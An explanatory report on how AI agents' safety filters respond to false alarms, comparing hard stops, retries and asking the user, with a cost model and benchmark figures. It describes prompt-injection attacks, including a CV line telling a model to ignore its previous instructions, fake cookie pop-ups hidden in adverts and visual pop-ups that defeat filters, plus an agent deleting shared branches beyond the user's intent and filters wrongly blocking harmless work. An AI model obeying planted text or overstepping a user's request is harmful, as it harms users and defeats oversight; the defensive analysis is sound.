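# Asking the user when an AI agent's safety filter raises a false alarm

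## What happens when a safety filter flags a harmless step

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by opening web pages, clicking, typing, running commands and editing files. An agent with access to a person's email or files can do serious damage, so developers often pair it with a *safety filter*, a separate model or set of rules that checks what the agent sees or is about to do. The filter raises a *flag*, or alarm, when something looks unsafe. Some flags are false alarms, and the harm they do depends on what the developer has set up to happen next. The run may end, the agent may look for a way around the flagged step, or the user may be asked to decide. Asking the user can save work that a false alarm would otherwise destroy, but it also allows the user to approve a real attack.

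### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. In the version described in Google's developer documentation for its computer-use models, an application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns a proposed action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing some text. The application carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or something stops it.

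Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) write the same loop in symbols in *WebAgentGuard*, a paper about a filter for web agents. The user gives an instruction *I*. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *ob*ₜ, which consists of a screenshot and the text of the page. It updates its internal state, *s*ₜ = U(*I*, *s*ₜ₋₁, *ob*ₜ), where *s*ₜ₋₁ holds its memory of the run so far. It then chooses an action, *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ), and the action changes the web environment from *e*ₜ to *e*ₜ₊₁ = T(*e*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Each step builds on the ones before it, so a run that fails late loses a lot of work. The same update also combines the user's instruction with a web page written by a stranger, which creates the security problem.

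Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train from Lyon to Marseille on Friday morning for under 60 euros. The agent opens the railway's site, fills in the search form, compares departures and picks one. At step 12 of a run that would take 20, the site redirects the agent to a separate ticket seller, where a cookie banner with buttons to accept or refuse covers half the page. The banner is ordinary, but the filter flags it as a fake.

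### Why an ordinary banner can look like an attack

Many of these filters exist to catch *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads while doing the user's task. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) described how applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, so an attacker without access to the application can still steer it by placing text where the application is likely to retrieve it.

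*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The CV contains a line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and report that this candidate is the best fit. Only the employer's prompt deserves trust, but the model receives both texts as input and may follow either. The result can be worse with an agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, lists unwanted payments and leaks of private data as possible outcomes, and points out that the planted text can appear in a user review or in third-party content on an otherwise legitimate page.

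Safety filters can flag harmless cookie banners because attackers can imitate them. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hides fake cookie pop-ups inside advertisements. An agent looking for the pop-up it has to dismiss clicks the fake one and lands on the attacker's site. The attack works well because virtually every browser task predictably involves dismissing a cookie banner. A filter that catches the fakes has to react to features that genuine banners share, and filters have wrongly flagged genuine banners in benchmark tests.

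### Where the filter sits

A filter can check what the agent reads, what the agent proposes to do, or both. Chen and colleagues built a filter that checks what the agent reads. At every step, it receives the same screenshot and page text as the agent and returns a yes or a no while the agent is still working out its next action. They deliberately kept the filter separate because an agent working on a task tends to put following instructions ahead of examining them.

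Action-side filters check a proposed click or command before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with two filters. One scans incoming files, web pages and command output. The other judges each consequential action using only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's own prose from this second filter's input so that the agent's arguments could not lead the filter to a bad decision, and removed file and web content because hostile instructions enter there. Chrome has a similar action checker, which according to Parker receives only metadata about the proposed action and never the raw page.

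This isolation deprives the filter of context. A command that uploads a file of passwords to an unknown server looks bad whatever prompted it, but a click is harder to judge. As Foerster and colleagues note, the same click action could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at those coordinates. In the ticket example, a filter that saw only "click at this point" would have little information to judge by, while a filter that sees the page has plenty but can misread it.

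Action filters also flag actions that no attacker prompted. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a codebase), and the agent started deleting the copies on the shared server. The agent may have gone further than the user meant, and only the user knew whether it had.

### Three responses to a flag

The simplest response to the flag at step 12 is a *hard stop*, which ends the run. This would be right if the banner were a trap, but it is genuine, so the user gets no ticket and the work of searching for, comparing and choosing a train is wasted. Starting again may not help, because the same banner will still be there.

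Under *deny-and-continue*, the flag blocks one action and the agent looks for another way without asking anyone. It might press "refuse" instead of "accept", or go back and find another seller. Claude Code's auto mode works like this, returning the refusal to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a human, or shuts the process down if no human is available.

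How well an agent can work around a flagged step depends on whether it has another way to reach the same end. A coding agent can often use a milder command. An agent buying a ticket may have no milder click if a banner covers the only page that sells it. If the filter has flagged the whole screen, it treats every action there as suspect, so the agent has to leave the page.

The last option is to ask the user. The run pauses and the user sees a warning about the banner, with a choice to continue or stop. In Chen and colleagues' rule, *g*ₜ is 1 if the filter approves step *t* and 0 if it flags it, and *h*ₜ is 1 if the user authorises the flagged step. The action goes ahead if *g*ₜ = 1, or if *g*ₜ = 0 and *h*ₜ = 1. Otherwise the run ends. In the example, the user recognises the banner as an ordinary cookie notice and chooses to continue, and the agent resumes from step 12 with its earlier work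 intact.

When the user refuses a flagged step, Google's *Computer Use* lets the application either close the session or tell the model about the refusal and let it try something else. The second option amounts to asking the user first and then falling back on deny-and-continue.

Some products respond more gently than any of these. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a flagged screenshot prompts the model to check whether an instruction really came from the user before acting on it. Anthropic adds that this extra protection is not ideal where no human is in the loop. Asking the user has the same limit, since nobody is there to confirm that a flagged cookie banner is harmless.

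### A low error rate can still mean mostly false alarms

Two numbers describe how often the agent asks the user needlessly, and people often confuse them. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless steps that the filter flags. The *false-alarm share* is the share of flagged steps that are harmless.

If an agent makes 500 bookings of 20 steps each, it takes 10,000 steps. If 10 of those steps are harmful and the safety filter has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the filter flags about 100 harmless steps. Even if it also catches all 10 harmful ones, about 91 per cent of the questions that reach users are about harmless steps, although the filter is right about 99 per cent of harmless steps.

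The cause is the rarity of real attacks. If *f* is the false positive rate, *r* the share of harmful steps that the filter catches and *p* the share of all steps that are harmful, then

false-alarm share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

As *p* shrinks towards zero, the share climbs towards 100 per cent for any filter whose *f* stays above zero. This makes test results easy to misread. Chen and colleagues' own evaluation set holds 500 attacked pages and 500 clean ones, a normal mix for such a set. With only the proportion of attacks changed, the same imaginary filter would raise 500 true alarms and 5 false ones, a false-alarm share of 1 per cent. A test's *precision*, the share of alarms that are real, is therefore a poor guide to everyday use unless attacks are about as rare in the test.

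The literature uses "false positive rate" for two different quantities. Anthropic uses it for the fraction of harmless actions that its filter blocks. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, use it for the share of alarms that come from safe runs, which is the false-alarm share.

Some measures count errors per step and others count errors per task. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a paper on protecting computer-use agents, defines its "false refusal rate" as the percentage of harmless tasks that fail immediately because the defence wrongly steps in. A low error rate per step can mean a much higher rate per task. If the false positive rate is 1 per cent per step and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-step run is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Under a hard stop, nearly a fifth of the bookings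 would fail. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a filter that wrongly flags one seller's banner will probably flag it again tomorrow. The failures would then fall mainly on that seller's customers, who might never be able to buy a ticket through the agent, while most users would notice nothing.

### Two kinds of question

Agents already ask their users many questions, mostly for reasons other than a safety filter's flag. A *routine permission prompt* appears because of the type of action, whether or not anything looks wrong, while a *filter-triggered confirmation* appears only because the filter flagged something.

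OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a browsing agent that was to ask the user before completing a purchase or sending an email, and a separate monitor that paused the run when it detected a suspected prompt injection on the screen. In the ticket example, the user would get a routine prompt before payment even if there were no filter. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* also lists its browser agent's confirmations for certain high-risk actions, such as downloading a file, separately from the filters, whose flags lead to an action being "blocked or paused for your approval".

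Google gives clicking "accept" on a cookie banner as an example of an action that may be risky and needs confirmation. A user could therefore be asked about a harmless banner even when the filter has raised no alarm, and might not be able to tell that question from one caused by a false alarm.

Routine prompts and safety alarms require different knowledge from the user, though. The user can answer "Buy this ticket for 54 euros?" because it is about what they want, but they may not be able to answer "Is this banner genuine?" because they may not have been watching the web page. On the other hand, an alarm indicates that something looked wrong, which a routine prompt doesn't, and people may read it more carefully for that reason. If the filter works well, alarms are also less frequent than routine prompts, which makes *habituation* less likely. Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning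 or question that keeps coming back. Anthropic describes the result of habituation to routine prompts as "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop looking.

Most of the data on how people answer agents come from routine permission prompts. For instance, the experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* had 1,053 paid testers, a large number for this field, but its intended baseline was what people approve when they click through permission prompts. These findings apply only by analogy to confirmation requests triggered by a filter. It is hard to guess whether people answer better or worse after an alarm, because some differences between the two situations would help them and others would hurt.

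### What a confirmation gains and what it gives away

Chen and colleagues' rule implies something useful about the trade. Take a filter with a hard stop and replace the stop with a question. Every step that ran before still runs, and some flagged steps now run too. If those steps are harmless, the agent finishes more of its legitimate tasks. If they are harmful, attacks that the hard stop would have blocked get through. So the case for asking rests on how much *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, a confirmation recovers, and on how far it raises the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. (The formulas for when the exchange is worth making need a decision model.)

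Neither measure captures the *interruption burden*, which is how often the user gets a question and how much time and attention each one takes. In the imaginary 500 bookings, the user gets 110 questions, about one for every four or five tickets. Yan and colleagues add that repeated false warnings can reduce trust in the filter and make people less willing to respond to the next one, so a heavy burden may also raise the attack success rate.

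The gain in utility is fairly easy to measure. A researcher can run the agent on harmless tasks with an *oracle user*, a simulated user who always answers correctly, and count how many more tasks the agent completes. The loss of protection is harder to measure because an oracle user refuses every harmful step, so the measured loss is always zero. Estimating it requires real or simulated users who sometimes approve harmful steps.

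## When asking the user is worth it: a decision model

A small model roughly estimates how many harmless runs are saved when the agent asks the user instead of stopping outright, and how many attacks get through. The arithmetic is original to this report, and the inputs are illustrative. The model assumes that the steps of a run are independent, that one user answers every question, and that the error rates of the filter and the user stay fixed. The assumption about the user's error rate is probably the weakest, and a later version of the model drops it.

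### How many harmless runs survive

Suppose a harmless task takes *n* steps and the filter has a false positive rate of *f* per step. Under a hard stop, the run finishes only if the filter passes every step, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If the system asks the user instead, a false alarm ends the run only when the user wrongly refuses. Let *a* be the probability that the user approves a harmless flagged step. Each step then ends the run with probability *f*(1 − *a*), so the run finishes with probability (1 − *f*(1 − *a*))ⁿ.

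With 50 steps, a false positive rate of 2 per cent and a user who approves 97 per cent of harmless flagged steps, asking the user raises survival from about 36 per cent to 97 per cent. The user answers about *nf* questions in a full run, or one in this case. The gain depends heavily on task length. At 10 steps, a hard stop still leaves 82 per cent of runs intact, so confirmation can save only the other 18 per cent. At 100 steps, a hard stop leaves 13 per cent intact, compared with 94 per cent with confirmation.

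*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a statistic that measures the same gain on working agents. TCR@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent completes with no more than *k* human interventions. TCR@0 corresponds to a hard stop, and an unlimited *k* corresponds to a user who approves everything the agent needs. In the imaginary 50-step task, most of the benefit comes from the first two questions. If the user always approved, allowing one question per run would raise completion from 36 to 74 per cent, and allowing two would raise it to 92 per cent.

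Kolluri and colleagues also point out that earlier work unfairly compared protected agents at *k* = 0 with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited approvals, which made the protection seem to hinder agents more than it did. They compute their own statistic on harmless runs and assume that the human approves, so it measures how much work a question can recover but not how many attacks get through.

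### How many attacks get through

For attacks, let *r* be the share of harmful steps that the filter catches, and *h* the share of caught steps that the user refuses when asked. A hard stop lets through a share 1 − *r* of harmful steps. If the agent asks for confirmation instead, a harmful step is blocked only if the filter catches it and the user refuses it, so a share 1 − *rh* gets through.

If the filter catches 90 per cent of harmful steps, a hard stop lets through 10 per cent. Asking the user to confirm lets through 19 per cent if the user refuses nine in ten of the harmful steps the filter flags, and 55 per cent if the user refuses half. If the user refuses only 13.6 per cent (*h* = 0.136), as people did in one experiment, 88 per cent get through, which makes the filter close to useless.

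*a* appears only in the survival formula, and *h* only in the attack formula. Someone who clicks "continue" on every warning has *a* = 1 and *h* = 0. All of this person's harmless runs survive, but all the attacks get through too, as if the agent had no filter. An evaluation that counts only completed tasks would give this user a perfect score.

### How likely a flagged step is to be harmful

The sensible response to a single flag depends on how likely the flagged step is to be harmful. That chance can be small even when the filter is accurate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about programs that scan a computer network's logs for break-ins.

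He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, touching ten records each, would make 20 of those records intrusive. If the detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, only about 66 per cent of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one harmless record in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false positive rate, a detector that caught only 70 per cent of intrusive records would still have 58 per cent real alarms.

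Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's steps is harmful, *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02. The same calculation then gives 0.9 true alarms and about 20 false ones per 1,000 steps, or about 22 false alarms for each true one. A flagged step has a 4.3 per cent chance of being harmful. If the filter caught every harmful step, it would still raise about 20 false alarms for each true one. To bring the ratio to one to one, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.09 per cent. One harmful step in 1,000 is also a high rate for someone who mostly visits ordinary websites. At one in 100,000, the same filter would raise about 2,200 false alarms for each true one.

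The alarms still have some value. A flag raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 4.3 per cent, and a 4.3 per cent chance of losing a month's rent is worth some trouble to avoid. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in network security, where acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

### Allow, ask or block

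When the filter flags a step, the developer can have the agent carry it out anyway, stop the run, or ask. Let *p* be the probability that the step is harmful, *H* the harm if a harmful step runs, *B* the value of going on if the step is harmless, and *c* the cost of a question. The expected losses are:

- allow: *pH*
- block: (1 − *p*)*B*
- ask: *c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*H* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B*

Asking always costs *c*. It also costs *H* when the user approves a harmful step, and *B* when the user refuses a harmless one. (The model counts nothing for work lost when the run stops at a real attack.) Comparing the expressions gives two conditions. Asking beats blocking when

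*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*H* < (1 − *p*)*aB*,

that is, when the question and the harm that slips past the user cost less than the work the user rescues. Asking beats allowing when

*c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*B* < *phH*,

that is, when the question and the work lost to wrong refusals cost less than the harm the user prevents.

The table shows the expected losses in euros for three flagged actions, using invented prices. A question costs €0.20, continuing is worth €5, the user approves 97 per cent of harmless steps, and *p* is the 4.3 per cent from above.

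| Flagged action | Harm *H* | Allow | Block | Ask, *h* = 0.9 | Ask, *h* = 0.5 | Ask, *h* = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible edit | 1 | 0.04 | 4.78 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Card payment | 200 | 8.62 | 4.78 | 1.21 | 4.65 | 7.79 |
| Bank transfer | 2,000 | 86.21 | 4.78 | 8.96 | 43.45 | 74.83 |

The agent should go ahead with the edit, which is so easy to undo that asking would not be worth the interruption even if the user always answered correctly. It should ask about the payment if the user refuses at least about half of harmful payments, and otherwise stop. It should block the transfer unless the user refuses about 95 per cent of harmful transfers. In practice *p* would also vary between actions, since attackers care more about payments than about edits.

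*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that irreversible actions, such as purchases, sent emails and deleted files, always warrant approval and reversible ones generally do not. The decision model gives the same result for the edit, but it blocks the transfer instead of asking, because asking a careless user is poor protection against a large loss. The guide, however, covers routine permission prompts, where *p* is far smaller, so blocking every transfer would make little sense there.

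### Where the rule comes from

The reasoning is adapted from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Horvitz's program LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook, read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz plotted each option's expected utility against that probability as a straight line. The lines cross at two points, so LookOut did nothing below the first, asked between the two, and acted above the second.

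The expected losses from a flag are also linear in *p*, so there are again two thresholds. With an attentive user (*h* = 0.9), asking about the card payment is worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.2 and 19 per cent. Below that range the agent should pay without asking, and above it the agent should stop the run. At *h* = 0.136 the range shrinks to between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent. If *a* + *h* is 1 or less, the range disappears even when asking itself adds no loss, because the user then approves harmful steps at least as readily as harmless ones. For a user with *a* = 0.97 and *h* = 0.136, the sum is 1.106, only just above that limit.

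Horvitz's thresholds depended on the circumstances. For instance, an unwanted calendar window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability that the user wants the window before opening it. But LookOut asked people only what they wanted, as a routine permission prompt does. Questions about a suspicious web page are harder to answer, which is why the model includes *h*.

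Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may decline to classify an input. The literature calls this the reject option, where "reject" means handing back the decision, not refusing the action. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that the system abstains when the expected penalty for its best guess exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to two classes. The system abstains when the probability of the positive class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for an error. If *c* is one fifth, the system should guess only when it is more than 80 per cent sure.

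Chow's rule is the special case of this model in which the user never errs (*a* = *h* = 1) and both kinds of mistake carry a loss of 1. Asking is then better than allowing when *p* > *c* and better than blocking when *p* < 1 − *c*. A safety filter's problem differs from Chow's only in that the two kinds of mistake carry unequal losses and the user can err.

Later researchers paid more attention to who receives the case. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) suggests a human expert, and distinguishes between handing over a case because the input is ambiguous and doing so because it is unlike anything in the training data. Attackers can produce unfamiliar inputs on purpose, and an ordinary user may not have the expertise to judge them. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) treats deferral to another model or a person as a problem closely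 related to abstention.

*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) applies the idea to agents and traces it to the reject option and work on "learning to defer". Its filter assigns probabilities to executing, asking and refusing. If refusal is the most probable, the filter refuses. Otherwise it computes P(execute) / [P(execute) + P(ask)] and lets the action run only if the result reaches a threshold that the developer can set. The best-balanced threshold was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a helpdesk system, so it was higher where a mistake would do more damage.

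That pattern fits the decision model but doesn't quite test it. Chen, Hu and Wang chose the thresholds to minimise the sum of two error rates, needless questions and missing ones, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Two language models supplied the labels, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the test set. The experiment therefore shows how well a filter can learn when to ask, but not whether people answer well when it does.

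Using a threshold also requires a decent estimate of *p*, which filters may not provide. Yan and colleagues found true and false alarms mixed together in the filters' own risk scores, with no clean cutoff between them. A high-scoring flag may be barely more likely to be real than a low-scoring one, which would leave the developer with little more than the average *p* for all flags.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) raises a more basic objection to trading harm against benefit at all. It also subtracts penalties for interruptions and questions from an agent's benefits, but it rejects treating missing authorisation as just another penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. If the user never permitted the agent to send money abroad, a high *B* does not create the permission. The rule is therefore best read as choosing among actions that the user has already allowed in principle. The fixed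 refusals in *SAFETY SENTRY* have a similar effect, since no threshold setting can turn one into an approval.

### Pricing the interruption and the lost work

The cost *c* includes more than the seconds it takes to click. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) has separate costs for notifying the person, for the time they take to answer, and for every period in which the task waits. Waiting can easily be the largest of these. If an agent asks about a banner two minutes after its user has gone to lunch, the question may take very little of the user's attention but delay the task by an hour.

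*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) defines utility as the reward from the task minus λ times the attention cost, where λ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. The attention cost varies between questions because some are more demanding or less justified than others. "Is this banner genuine?" would probably be both demanding and poorly justified.

*B* grows during the run because stopping later wastes more work. Asking the user is therefore worth it more often for a late flag than for an early one with the same *p* and *H*.

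In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extend this to ordinary agent mistakes. They note that Horvitz's method covers single decisions, whereas an agent's error at one step spoils the steps after it. Their model multiplies the success probabilities of successive steps, much as the survival formula does. It adds up the time a person needs to confirm a result, find the first error and correct it, and the time the agent needs to redo the work, then schedules checks to minimise the expected total. In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, this schedule cut completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end.

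The result supports the general approach, but the model assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is correct. In the researchers' preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

### When more questions make the user less careful

So far we have treated *h* as constant, which makes a more sensitive filter look safer because raising *r* then always lowers 1 − *rh*. But a more sensitive filter usually also causes more false alarms, and habituation may then lower *h*.

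Suppose the user runs ten 50-step tasks a week, and *h* falls as the number of weekly questions *q* rises, according to *h* = 0.9 / (1 + *q*/20). The curve and the three filter settings in the table are invented. The last two columns give the share of attacks that get through.

| Filter setting | *r* | *f* | Questions a week | *h* | Hard stop | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.70 | 0.2% | 1 | 0.86 | 30% | 40% |
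| Middle | 0.90 | 2% | 10 | 0.60 | 10% | 46% |
| Strict | 0.97 | 10% | 50 | 0.26 | 3% | 75% |

The strict filter gives the best protection when it triggers a hard stop, but the worst when it triggers a question to the user. In general, making the filter more sensitive helps only while *r* grows by a larger percentage than *h* shrinks.

A developer could easily miss that three attacks in four get through when the agent asks the user. With a hard stop, fewer than 1 per cent of harmless 50-step runs would finish under the strict filter, so nobody would ship it. Asking raises that to about 86 per cent, which makes the product seem usable.

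Experiments would have to measure how fast *h* falls. Axelsson believed that a low share of real alarms would quickly teach a security officer to ignore them all, but he acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. He relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms were false. When one step in 1,000 is harmful, about 96 per cent of the middle filter's alarms are false. But an agent's user is not a control-room operator, and one question per task may be too few to make the user stop paying attention.

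If habituation works this way, *q* should probably include routine permission prompts, because the user has to answer those too. Removing needless prompts might then improve the user's answers to the alarms. *Ask Less, Ask Better* puts a hard cap on an agent's discretionary questions, which is reasonable when the questions only clarify a preference. Safety alarms are harder to cap, because once the quota runs out, the system must still either run or block the next flagged step.

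Kolluri and colleagues reduce the number of questions by changing what the user approves. Their example is a harmless email with a ten-item to-do list. If the agent asks about each resulting action, the user gets ten questions, but if it asks whether to trust the email, the user gets only one. However, one mistaken "yes" to a malicious email would approve all ten actions. Whether that is worse than asking ten times depends on whether the user would actually read ten separate warnings.

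### When the agent can find another way

Under deny-and-continue, a false alarm makes the agent retry but only sometimes ends the run, and the user doesn't have to answer anything. Let *g* be the probability that the agent finds another route after a harmless step is blocked. The share of harmless runs that survive is then (1 − *f*(1 − *g*))ⁿ, which is the confirmation formula with the agent's ability to find another route in place of the user's judgement. With 50 steps and *f* = 0.02, about 61 per cent of harmless runs survive if the agent gets around half of its false alarms, and 82 per cent survive if it gets around four in five.

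If each retry costs *d*, asking beats deny-and-continue only when

*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*H* < (1 − *p*)[*d* + (*a* − *g*)*B*].

Asking now helps only if the user saves a task that the agent could not have saved alone. In the card payment example, suppose the user is attentive (*h* = 0.9) and a retry costs €0.10. If the agent finds another route 80 per cent of the time (*g* = 0.8), the left side is about 1.06 and the right side is 0.91, so the agent should try another route without asking. If a banner covers the only page that sells the ticket and *g* drops to 0.2, the right side rises to 3.78 and the question is worth asking.

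That comparison makes deny-and-continue look slightly better than it is, because it ignores the chance that an agent under an attacker's influence will retry the harmful step in another form. If the filter catches 90 per cent of attempts and judges each one independently, an attack has a 27 per cent chance of getting through in three attempts, up from 10 per cent in one. A limit on consecutive refusals, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, keeps that chance from rising further.

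A developer can combine the two responses and ask only when the agent has found no way around the flag. With *g* = 0.8, the middle filter would then produce two questions a week, down from ten, and about 99 per cent of harmless runs would survive. On the invented habituation curve, *h* would rise from 0.60 to 0.82. The share of attacks let through would fall from 46 to about 13 per cent if the agent finds a safe route past real attacks equally often and never retries the harmful step. Much of that improvement depends on *g*. For a browsing agent stuck behind a banner, *g* could be close to zero, and nearly every flag would then reach the user.

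## How often filters flag harmless steps: benchmark results

The false positive rates in the decision model, 0.2 to 10 per cent per step, were invented. Published benchmarks give rates from about 0.2 to 91 per cent. The range is so wide partly because some filters are far worse than others, and partly because researchers chose different harmless pages and counted false alarms per step, per page or per task.

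### Web agents on ordinary pages

In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured false positives on 802 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents work on websites such as a forum, a shop and a code repository. They assumed every page was harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive, and they counted flags per step. A language model judged which tasks the agent completed with and without the filter.

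WebAgentGuard-8b, the larger version of Chen and colleagues' filter, flagged 13.12 per cent of the steps of an agent running on GPT-4o, and task completion fell by 7.88 percentage points. WARD-2b, a newer filter by some of the same researchers, flagged 0.25 per cent of steps, and task completion fell by 0.25 points. The gap between the two filters was about as wide when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Flash.

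The tasks took about nine and a half steps on average. If errors were independent, a 13.12 per cent rate per step would put at least one false alarm in about 74 per cent of runs, so a loss of 7.88 points is surprisingly small. This is probably partly because the agent would have failed many of the flagged tasks anyway, and stopping those runs doesn't lower the completion rate. The same filter could therefore lower a more capable agent's completion rate by more.

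False alarms are also more common on some sites than others. WebAgentGuard-8b flagged 19.55 per cent of the GPT-4o agent's steps on the forum, where completion fell by 16.28 points, and 6.20 per cent on the map site, where it fell by 3.91 points. Cao and colleagues note that many filters mistake harmless text that reads like instructions, such as tutorials and support pages, for an attack. Forum posts often contain instructions too.

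WARD's training data contained about 177,000 samples, roughly half of them harmless. A language model wrote both malicious and harmless messages for the same pages, and the researchers inserted them in the same kinds of pop-ups, banners, comments and emails, so the filter could not do well by learning that a pop-up means an attack.

A low false positive rate on one set of pages may not carry over to another. Cao and colleagues also tested the filters on a separate set of samples, about half of them attacks. The reported accuracy and recall imply that WebAgentGuard-8b and WARD-2b each flagged about 1.3 per cent of the harmless samples in that set, but on WebArena their false positive rates differed by a factor of about 50.

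### Pop-ups that look ordinary

WARD's low rate on WebArena is weak evidence of how it would perform on pages where attacks and harmless content look the same. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 such pages for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. Most pop-ups in earlier benchmarks spelled out the malicious task, and WARD-2b stopped all of the ones that Zhang and colleagues re-ran as complete attacks. The new pop-ups carried ordinary text, such as a notice that the session had expired and a button to sign in, but the button's link started a download or opened a page controlled by the attacker.

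The researchers tested two types of agent. One saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's clickable elements. They counted a run as compromised if the agent requested the file, typed into the fake sign-in form or granted the permission before the filter raised an alarm. With WARD-2b running, the attack compromised 91.5 per cent of the screenshot-only agent's runs and 87.0 per cent of the other agent's. Without a filter, the figures were 92.0 and 89.3 per cent, so WARD-2b gave almost no protection.

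Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2b on their attack pages, and the compromise rate fell to 0 per cent for both agents. To test for false alarms, they replaced the text on the same pop-up pages with a legitimate notice and removed the malicious payload. The false-alarm rate on these pages rose from 1.1 per cent to 38.9 per cent for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7 per cent for the other. On harmless versions of an older benchmark's pop-ups, it rose from zero to 45.6 and 42.1 per cent respectively.

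These rates apply to pages with pop-ups, so they don't mean the filter would flag three quarters of all steps. They would still severely limit an agent under a hard stop. If errors were independent, an agent that met two harmless pop-ups would get past both about 37 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 5 per cent at the higher one.

The false alarms came back because the new attacks differ from harmless pages mainly in the link's destination, which the screenshot doesn't show. The filter could tell the older attacks apart by their wording. If a harmful and a harmless pop-up look identical, a filter given only the screenshot has to flag both or neither. In the model, *r* and *f* are then equal for that kind of pop-up, and retraining can only raise or lower them together.

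WARD also receives the page's HTML, which contains the link addresses. But Cao and colleagues reduce the HTML to its text and tag names before the filter reads it, which presumably discards the addresses. A filter that kept them might do better. Some of the increase in false alarms may also come from retraining on too few harmless pop-ups relative to attack pages. The perfect score may be partly due to the filter having been trained on such attacks.

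Checking the agent's actions instead of the page produced different false alarms. DeAction, a filter that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's task, reduced the compromise rate to 60.9 per cent for the screenshot-only agent and 70.4 per cent for the other agent, before the attackers adapted. It did this mostly by flagging clicks on requests to allow notifications or install a browser extension as unrelated to the task.

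Accepting cookies is also unrelated to finding a cheap hotel. Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on harmless pages, half of them clean and half with an ordinary cookie banner. It raised alarms in 5 of 60 runs by the screenshot-only agent and 43 of 60 runs by the other agent. Since only 30 of the 60 runs used clean pages, at least 13 of the 43 alarms came from runs with a cookie banner. The researchers had replaced DeAction's language model, so it may do better with the original. The filters that check page content raised no alarms on the same pages, but most of them had also missed nearly all the attacks.

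### Genuine and fake cookie banners

Foerster and colleagues found the same problem in an agent whose design prevents most other injections. Their agent adapts CaMeL, a method for separating planning from untrusted data, to computer use. A planning model writes the whole plan, including fallback branches, before it receives anything from the screen. A second model looks at the screen and answers questions in the plan, such as where the cookie pop-up is. A malicious page can't add steps to the plan, but a fake cookie pop-up can make the second model answer wrongly.

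The researchers tried two ways of catching the fake banners. One compared the second model's answer with the DOM, the browser's structured record of the page. This worked on static Google adverts, because the DOM showed that the supposed cookie banner was inside a frame labelled "Advertisement". It failed on HTML5 adverts, where the attack replaced that frame with a cookie frame.

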